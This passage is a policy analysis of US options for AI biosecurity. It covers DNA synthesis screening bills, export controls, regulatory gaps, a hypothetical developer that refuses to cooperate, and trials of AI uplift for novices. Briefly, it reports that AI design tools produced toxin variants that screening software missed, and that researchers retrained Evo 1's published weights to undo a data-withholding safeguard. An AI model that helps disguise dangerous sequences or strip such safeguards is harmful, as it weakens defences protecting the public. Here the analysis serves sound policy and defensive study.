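ARI's *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025) supported the call for legislation and suggested that Congress clarify the two select agent statutes to plainly authorize rules on DNA synthesis and benchtop machines. HHS could argue that it already has some of this power, because the statutes let it regulate transfers of listed agents and its regulations already count some genomes as agents. A rule requiring every supplier to check orders for those genomes would stay close to the statutes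 and might survive in court. But a rule covering every order of 50 nucleotides or more, including harmless sequences and pieces of unlisted viruses, would be much harder to justify as regulation of listed agents. Under *Loper Bright*, HHS couldn't count on a judge accepting its reading of the statutes.

### Bills that would make screening mandatory

The main bill, the U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (S. 3741), would have the Secretary of Commerce issue binding regulations. Senators Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, introduced it on January 29, 2026. PolicyRisk's summary says suppliers would have to screen orders, verify customers, undergo audits and help detect split orders, the tactic that worries Esvelt. Civil penalties could reach $500,000 for an individual and $750,000 for a company.

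The bill would also give the White House 90 days to assess federal oversight of biosecurity, according to *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026 is a Major Step* (Evans, Lim and Jeffery, 2026). That could help with a problem no screening rule can solve, which is that HHS, the Department of Agriculture, the Commerce Department and the research funders each control only part of that oversight.

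| Bill | What it would do | Agency | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Securing Gene Synthesis Act | Require suppliers to screen | HHS | Introduced in 2023, expired in January 2025 |
| S. 3741 | Require suppliers to screen orders and customers | Commerce | Introduced, referred to the Senate Commerce Committee |
| H.R. 10197 | Regulate screening, probably more narrowly | Not settled between the chambers | Introduced in the House |
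| H.R. 3029 | Fund research and technical standards for screening | NIST | Not enacted |
| H.R. 4729 | Put Executive Order 14292 into statute | Funding agencies, mainly | Introduced July 23, 2025 |

The Securing Gene Synthesis Act, sponsored by Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts and Representative Anna Eshoo of California, both Democrats, would have given the job of regulating gene synthesis to HHS, which runs much of the select agent program and knows pathogens well. S. 3741 would give it to Commerce, which contains both NIST and the export control bureau and is used to regulating companies. Either department could work if Congress provided the staff.

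ChinaTalk mentions a narrower House bill, probably H.R. 10197, from Representatives August Pfluger, a Texas Republican, and Chrissy Houlahan, a Pennsylvania Democrat. According to CongressDocket's summary, H.R. 3029 would improve the technical standards, but companies don't have to follow NIST standards unless another rule requires it. H.R. 4729, listed in LegiPlex's *US Federal House Bill HB4729* (2025), would make the 2025 order harder to revoke, but it would do little about private laboratories because the order only calls for a strategy on them.

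Support for mandatory screening is unusually broad. Senator Cotton's office lists endorsements from several companies the bill would regulate, including Twist Bioscience, Integrated DNA Technologies and Ginkgo Bioworks. In June 2026, researchers and former officials used GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) to call for a law requiring screening and recordkeeping. The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists* reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also signed. Signing was easy for them because the costs would fall mostly on DNA suppliers, so their signatures are little evidence of whether they would accept a binding rule on their own models.

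One objection is that companies that help write the rules may shape them to suit themselves, a danger Hopkins calls regulatory capture. Another is that an American law would not govern sales between foreign suppliers and foreign customers, and ChinaTalk puts about 34 percent of the world's DNA suppliers in China. The Washington Examiner's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech* argues that Chinese companies would adopt American standards to keep their American customers. That seems likely for suppliers that export to the United States, but much less likely for the rest.

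AI may also make screening less effective. Gammack warns that a design tool could change a sequence so much that it no longer resembles a known toxin but still encodes a protein that works like one. In October 2025, Microsoft scientists and their colleagues reported that design tools had produced many altered toxin sequences that existing screening software missed. The software makers then fixed most of the problem. A statute would therefore need to let the agency update the tests. NTI wants rules within a year of enactment, a review every two years, and checks against AI-designed sequences.

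Like the AI bills, these bills will expire in January. NTI hopes the sponsors will combine the Senate and House versions and pass one bill early in the next Congress. Gammack also mentions a California bill, AB 1864, but customers could avoid a California screening law by ordering from a supplier in another state.

### Export controls on biological equipment

Export controls bind private companies, even those that receive no federal funding. The Commerce Control List includes many dangerous pathogens and toxins, as well as genetic material that codes for some of their harmful traits. In 2003 a jury convicted Thomas Butler, a plague researcher at Texas Tech University, of exporting plague bacteria to Tanzania without a license and of fraud involving his research contracts.

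The list also covers equipment that could help produce a weapon, such as large fermenters for growing microbes, certain dryers that turn them into powder, and machines that can make long continuous strands of DNA. Companies generally need a license to send this equipment outside the Australia Group, about forty governments that coordinate their controls on chemical and biological items. In January 2025 the Commerce Department added some advanced instruments for measuring cells and proteins, partly because the data they produce could help train biological design tools.

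Under these rules, a DNA supplier may need an export license to send a piece of a dangerous virus to a hospital laboratory in Germany, but could sell the same piece to a buyer in Nevada without checking the buyer's identity. The 2024 framework reflected this difference by making suppliers check foreign orders against the export list as well as the select agent list, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. The export rules at least give suppliers that ship abroad a legal reason to know what they are making.

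### Who is left out

Everyone in the United States has to obey the criminal ban on developing biological weapons, and employers have to follow workplace safety law. The export rules apply to anyone who sends controlled items abroad or shares controlled technology with foreigners. Beyond these, as of December 2026, no federal biosecurity rule binds:

- a frontier developer, over what its models can tell American users about making or improving a pathogen
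- a privately funded group that builds or publishes a biological design tool
- a DNA supplier that sells only to privately funded customers in the United States, unless it makes something that counts as a select agent
- those customers, when they order anything short of a select agent
- a privately funded company that stores pathogens that are not on the list, or makes them more dangerous, as long as the result is not a select agent either
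- a private owner of a benchtop DNA machine, unless the machine makes a select agent

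## Choosing a legal instrument for AI biosecurity

No single rule would suit everyone on that list. A frontier developer can test a chatbot for dangerous knowledge, but a DNA supplier never sees the chatbot, and a university group that posts a design tool online may not know who downloads it. Choosing a legal instrument is easier for one task at a time.

The table lists five tasks and the strongest instrument available to the federal or a state government for each as of December 2026. Ideally, an instrument would bind a private developer that refuses to cooperate, take effect quickly, outlast the president who introduced it, and survive a lawsuit. California's law comes closest, but it lets developers choose their own tests.

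| Task | Strongest instrument today | Does it bind the unwilling? | Start and duration | Risk in court | What a statute would add |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing models for biological capability | California's SB 53 | Yes, if the developer is large | In force; ends only if the state or Congress acts | Low so far | Tests that the government sets |
| Reporting dangerous results | Defense Production Act, section 705 | Yes | Weeks to months; expires December 11, 2026, unless Congress renews it | Moderate | A duty to report without waiting for a request |
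| Safeguards on access to a model | Export-control letter | Yes, but only over foreign users | Hours; officials can withdraw it at any time | High | Power over use by Americans, with a hearing |
| Control of design tools and sensitive data | Conditions on federal grants | No | Months; a new administration can drop them | Low for funded work | Coverage of privately funded tools and data |
| Screening of synthesis orders | November 2026 screening policy | No | Full force in October 2027; a new administration can revise it | Low | Coverage of every supplier and customer |

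### Why the tasks need different rules

A developer that chooses its own tests could rely on a multiple-choice quiz about viruses, which is easy to run but reveals little about whether the model could help a novice grow one. *Deterrence by Resilience*, a report from Harvard's Belfer Center (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade et al., 2026), recommends that Congress authorize a federal body to write binding rules on testing. The tests would check whether a model can write workable instructions for making or altering a pathogen, help a non-expert overcome the practical problems that usually stop them, make a pathogen more harmful, or help someone get around existing safeguards. Outsiders would have to be able to reproduce the results.

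The same proposal would make developers report "demonstrated dangerous model capabilities", even if nobody had misused the model. This would fill a gap in the state laws, which don't treat a worrying test result as a reportable incident. But a developer that must report whatever it finds has a reason not to test, so Congress would need to require the tests as well. The Defense Production Act has the same weakness, because it gives the government clearer power to demand existing results than to require new tests.

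Access to a model is much easier to control when the model stays on its developer's computers. OpenAI, for example, offers GPT-Rosalind, its life sciences model, to vetted biodefense groups and governments instead of the general public. OpenAI chose this restriction and could drop it. Google DeepMind at first let outside researchers use AlphaFold 3, which predicts protein structures, only through a web server. After researchers complained, it released the code and offered the weights to academics on request.

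A model's safeguards may not last once its developer publishes the weights. The developers of Evo 1, a model trained on genomes, left some virus data out of the training so that the model would not generate dangerous viruses. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues report that other researchers trained the published model further on the missing data, which made it significantly better at predicting traits such as virulence. A rule on access therefore has to apply before publication.

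Few makers of design tools do even as much to safeguard them as Evo's makers did. The Harvard report cites a review by the research group Epoch AI, which covered about 370 biological models and found that fewer than 3 percent of the papers accompanying them described any safeguards.

Grant conditions suit this task fairly well, because many of the tools come from universities and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) already has a system that agencies could copy. Researchers must apply to a committee for sensitive human genetic data from one of its databases, and they can use the riskiest data only on a secure remote system. A February 2026 proposal in the journal *Science* would place similar controls on a small share of new pathogen data and leave most biological data open. The Nuclear Threat Initiative has proposed four levels of access for the tools themselves. A funding agency could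 probably write either scheme into new awards within months.

According to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026), NIH Director Jay Bhattacharya wrote that under the July 2026 research policy "the entirety of the biomedical research enterprise must assess and monitor risks". But the policy's penalties are losses of federal money, so a privately funded group could ignore it. Congress could pass a law that covers everyone, and the Harvard report recommends including models below the general computing threshold if they have dangerous biological abilities or were trained on biological data.

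Congress also has bills on biological data, but they have aims other than deciding which data a developer may use to train a model. One of them, H.R. 10568, would have the federal cybersecurity agency protect genetic data systems from malicious actors, as National Law Review's *Bipartisan, Bicameral Bills Would Designate Biotechnology and Biomanufacturing as Critical Infrastructure* explains.

Synthesis screening will take the longest to start, but it applies to a physical step that many attackers would need. In 2017 Canadian researchers rebuilt horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from DNA fragments ordered from a commercial supplier. The supplier checked orders against lists of regulated pathogens, but horsepox shares so much DNA with related viruses that its fragments did not necessarily stand out. Software that checks what a sequence is likely to do, as well as what it resembles, might catch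 more such orders.

A customer could also avoid handling DNA by sending a design to a cloud laboratory, where automated equipment runs experiments for remote clients. Federal biosafety-level requirements apply to these laboratories only if they receive federal funding, and a statute that covered only DNA suppliers would not change that.

### If the developer refuses to cooperate

Suppose that in early December 2026 an American company tests an unreleased general-purpose model and finds that it gives novices substantial help with growing and modifying a dangerous virus. The company has no federal grants or contracts, and it is large enough to fall under the heavier duties in California's law. It has told nobody about the result and wants to release the model anyway. The table shows what each legal instrument could require the company to do.

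| Instrument | That day | Six months later | After a change of president |
|---|---|---|---|
| State laws | Follow its own safety framework | The same, and publish a summary of the risk if it releases the model | The same, unless Congress has displaced the laws |
| Defense Production Act | Hand over existing test results, if officials ask | The same, if Congress has renewed the Act | Only what the new president decides to ask for |
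| Export letter | Keep foreign employees and customers away from the model | The same, unless a court has blocked the letter | Nothing, if the new administration withdraws it |
| Federal Trade Commission | Nothing | Answer a study order, and defend a lawsuit if it has broken a public promise | Obey any settlement it has signed |
| Grants, contracts and testing agreements | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
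| A statute on testing and reporting, if Congress passes one | Nothing | Test and report, if the duties start at once | Test and report, though enforcement may weaken |

On the first day, the government's biggest problem is that it probably doesn't know about the result. The company doesn't have to tell California immediately, and no federal agency has a standing requirement to report such results. But California's law protects employees who work on catastrophic risks if they warn the authorities, so officials might hear from someone inside the company.

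If they did, they could demand the test results under the Defense Production Act, provided they acted before December 11. The demand might have the best chance in court if HHS made it to plan vaccines and treatments, because HHS already holds the Act's powers over medical supplies. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues describe how HHS and the Commerce Department can run a compulsory survey together, although the survey they describe is of suppliers for a biological emergency. The results would help the government understand the danger better, but it still could not stop the release.

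The Act might also let the government order access to the model through a priority contract, even though the company has never sold to the government. The company could answer that it doesn't yet supply this model to anyone.

An export letter could take foreign engineers off the project within hours, which might seriously delay a company that employs many of them. The legal argument for the letter would be somewhat better than it was against Anthropic in June, because engineers see code and technical details, while Anthropic's customers saw only answers. But the company could continue with its American staff and sell the model to Americans once it had a way to check citizenship. If it planned to give the weights away, it would argue that export rules don't cover published software.

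California could act only if the company broke its own framework, for example by releasing the model without safeguards the framework required. The penalty would be small for a company of this size, and the company could avoid it by openly weakening the framework first.

By June 2027 New York's law would also apply, and the FTC would have had time to demand the company's test results for an industry study. If the company had released the model after promising not to, the FTC could be preparing a deception case. But no agency would have finished a regulation keeping the model off the market, because no existing statute clearly authorizes one. Even a new statute might not help by then. The American AI Security Act would send the model to the NSA for up to 60 days, but only after the Commerce Department wrote the necessary rules.

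If the company had already published the weights, nothing in the table would get them back.

A new president will take office in January 2029 if Trump serves his full term. The new administration could abandon the demand for reports and withdraw the export letter on its first day, or it could make both stricter. An FTC settlement would be harder to undo. These settlements commonly last 20 years, so a company that broke a safety promise in 2027 might still have to give the government regular outside audits in the 2040s. A later commission could fail to enforce the settlement, but the company would remain bound by it.

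If the company is determined, careful, and willing to sell only to Americans or publish the weights, no existing instrument would reliably stop it from releasing the model. The government could probably obtain the test results and might delay the release. Whether that is acceptable for another year or two depends on how much current models help someone trying to make a biological weapon.

### How strong is the evidence of danger?

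The best evidence on novices comes from a randomized trial by Hong and colleagues (2026), *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. The trial assigned 153 novices to work with AI models or with the internet alone. Over eight weeks in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, they attempted five tasks that together resemble the process of building a virus from its genetic code. Only 5.2 percent of those with AI (about four people) completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6 percent of those without it (about five people).

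It is somewhat reassuring that a chatbot did not turn most beginners into competent virologists, even with 39 four-hour sessions. But so few people in either group finished that the trial could hardly have detected a difference in completion. The group with AI did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. The researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have modestly reduced the chance of success or more than doubled it.

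The trial also used models from mid-2025, which developers have since replaced several times. It tested novices, so it provides little evidence about how much models would help a trained biologist with one difficult step. The Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry body, helped fund the trial and had a representative on its advisory board, although the funders had no authority over the design. No one appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models.

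A second study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), found a much larger effect, but it tested only tasks done on computers. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered written and multiple-choice questions, and 47 people with science backgrounds and programming experience worked on longer coding tasks. Novices with AI models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet, and on some tests they beat experts who had no AI.

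The two results are compatible. Many of the problems that stop a beginner in a laboratory are practical, such as keeping cells alive or noticing contamination, and a good answer on a screen may not be enough to solve them. The second study therefore does not show that AI makes a novice four times as likely to produce a virus. Later models may still help more than the laboratory trial found, particularly if they can watch an experiment through a camera and correct errors as they happen.

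The latest developer assessments are more worrying. In September 2026 Anthropic concluded that one of its models had reached the company's threshold for help with known biological weapons, but not its higher threshold for novel ones. This assessment covers newer models than the trial did, and a company has little commercial reason to exaggerate such a danger. But Anthropic wrote the thresholds and made the judgment itself, and outsiders can't fully check it. A company may also declare a threshold reached as a precaution, so the finding doesn't show that an attack has become easy. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues point out that nobody outside the companies audits these decisions, and that developers face no consequence for weakening their commitments. They note that earlier in 2026 Anthropic replaced a policy of pausing or stopping with one based on reports and plans for reducing risk.

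The evidence on design tools is more about experts than novices. In September 2025, scientists at Stanford and the Arc Institute, a nonprofit research center, reported that they had used Evo models to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. Sixteen of the designs produced working viruses. Viruses that infect people are harder to design, and the scientists had a good laboratory and years of training. But their work makes it hard to argue that these tools are useful only for small changes to a protein.

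This evidence is weak support for a ban on releasing capable models, but it is enough to justify making developers test whether their models help people work with pathogens and report what they find. NIH or CAISI could improve the evidence without any new power over companies by paying to repeat the laboratory trial with current models. The new trial could also include people with some training.

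### Which step should come first?

Some people would use existing executive powers first and ask Congress for more later. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues say the government could use procurement and financial incentives immediately, without a new statute. They would make federal contracts, grants and computing credits depend on basic biological safety requirements, and reward developers that exceed them. LawAI expected that major AI legislation could be months or years away, so any oversight in the meantime would have to rely on existing law.

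The best objection is that these measures mostly affect organizations that want something from the government, so they would not affect the company in the worked example. They can also take longer than they seem to. The new synthesis-screening policy will take full effect about three and a half years after the White House issued the first framework.

ARI welcomed a funding requirement for synthesis screening but said Congress should put it into law to prevent "policy whiplash between administrations". Otherwise, a supplier might reasonably hesitate to buy screening equipment to comply with a rule that could be revoked. ARI also wanted Congress to let agencies keep updating the details.

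Waiting for a statute makes more sense for compulsory measures than for voluntary ones. Few people would object to more voluntary testing while Congress debates. But if a president uses a broad reading of an old law to block a model and loses in court, the ruling could narrow that law for every later president, and the developer might stop cooperating. Mark and Scher advise lawmakers to choose policies that courts will uphold, and think a release-approval system could survive a free-speech challenge if Congress authorized it. MeriTalk reports that Representative Gottheimer, who introduced the American AI Security Act, argues that voluntary testing can't replace mandatory review.

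A disaster could happen before Congress acts, though. Mark and Scher themselves list cases in which the government acted only after a disaster. Congress created the Federal Aviation Administration after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956, and it reformed financial regulation after the 2008 crisis put millions of people out of work. Their main concern is AI that escapes human control, but the point applies to an epidemic too. Even if Congress passed a synthesis bill in the spring of 2027, suppliers might have no binding duties until the spring of 2028 if the Commerce Department were given a year to write the rules, as NTI suggests.

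Congress can shorten that delay by putting simple duties in the statute. Requirements to keep records of DNA orders, or to report a dangerous test result within a few days, don't need a long rulemaking, although a technical standard for screening software does. Mark and Scher worry that ordinary rulemaking is too slow for AI, which is a good reason for Congress to leave as little as possible to rulemaking at the start.

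A third group would regulate DNA synthesis first. An open letter to Congress in June 2026 asked for this, and the Foundation for American Innovation says it helped organize the letter (*In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*, 2026). According to Mint's *AI is making bioweapons easier to design*, the letter warned that the knowledge barriers that have kept bad actors from biological weapons may "meaningfully erode". If AI does erode those barriers, controlling the materials becomes more important.

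The legal case for this order is strong. Congress has regulated dangerous biological materials since 1996, and the sale of DNA is plainly commerce. A screening rule doesn't stop anyone from publishing software or reading a chatbot's answer, so a free-speech challenge would be weak. Inspectors can also check compliance fairly easily by placing a suspicious order and seeing how the supplier responds, while no one has such a simple test for whether a chatbot is safe.

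Screening doesn't depend on which model the customer used, so it offers some protection against models that no American regulator controls, including those whose weights are already public. The records the letter requests would help even when screening failed, because investigators could use them to trace who had bought the material.

Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* reports that the main Senate bill, S. 3741, would create a place at NIST to test biosecurity tools. The bill would also require a plan to fill gaps in federal oversight, and agencies would start carrying out that plan as far as current law allows. So the bill could lead to some executive action before Congress fills the remaining gaps.

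The best objection is that design tools can disguise a dangerous sequence, and some attackers would not need to order DNA. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) concludes that no single measure can close all the gaps, partly because people can run open models without company oversight.

Passing a popular bill on DNA suppliers also carries a political risk, because members of Congress might then feel that they had dealt with AI biosecurity and leave the developers whose executives supported the bill with no new duties. But tying screening to a broad AI framework looks riskier, since a fight over state laws or release approval could defeat both. Hopkins already lists congressional gridlock as an obstacle to screening, despite screening's support in both parties.

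Legislating on synthesis first is the most convincing of these options, provided it isn't used as a reason to delay everything else. The sponsors could reintroduce their bills in January 2027. Meanwhile, the administration could pay for a new laboratory trial and, if Congress renews the Defense Production Act, ask developers for the results of tests they have already run. Neither the trial nor the request would require the government to decide which models may go on sale.

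Congress could then add a short provision requiring AI developers to test whether their models can help people with pathogens and to report the results. It could leave the question of government approval for model releases to a separate bill. Gottheimer said of AI legislation in the next Congress, "We're not going to be able to boil the ocean on day one." A competent agency would have to receive the reports, but the results would give members better evidence for deciding whether the government should have the power to hold back a model.
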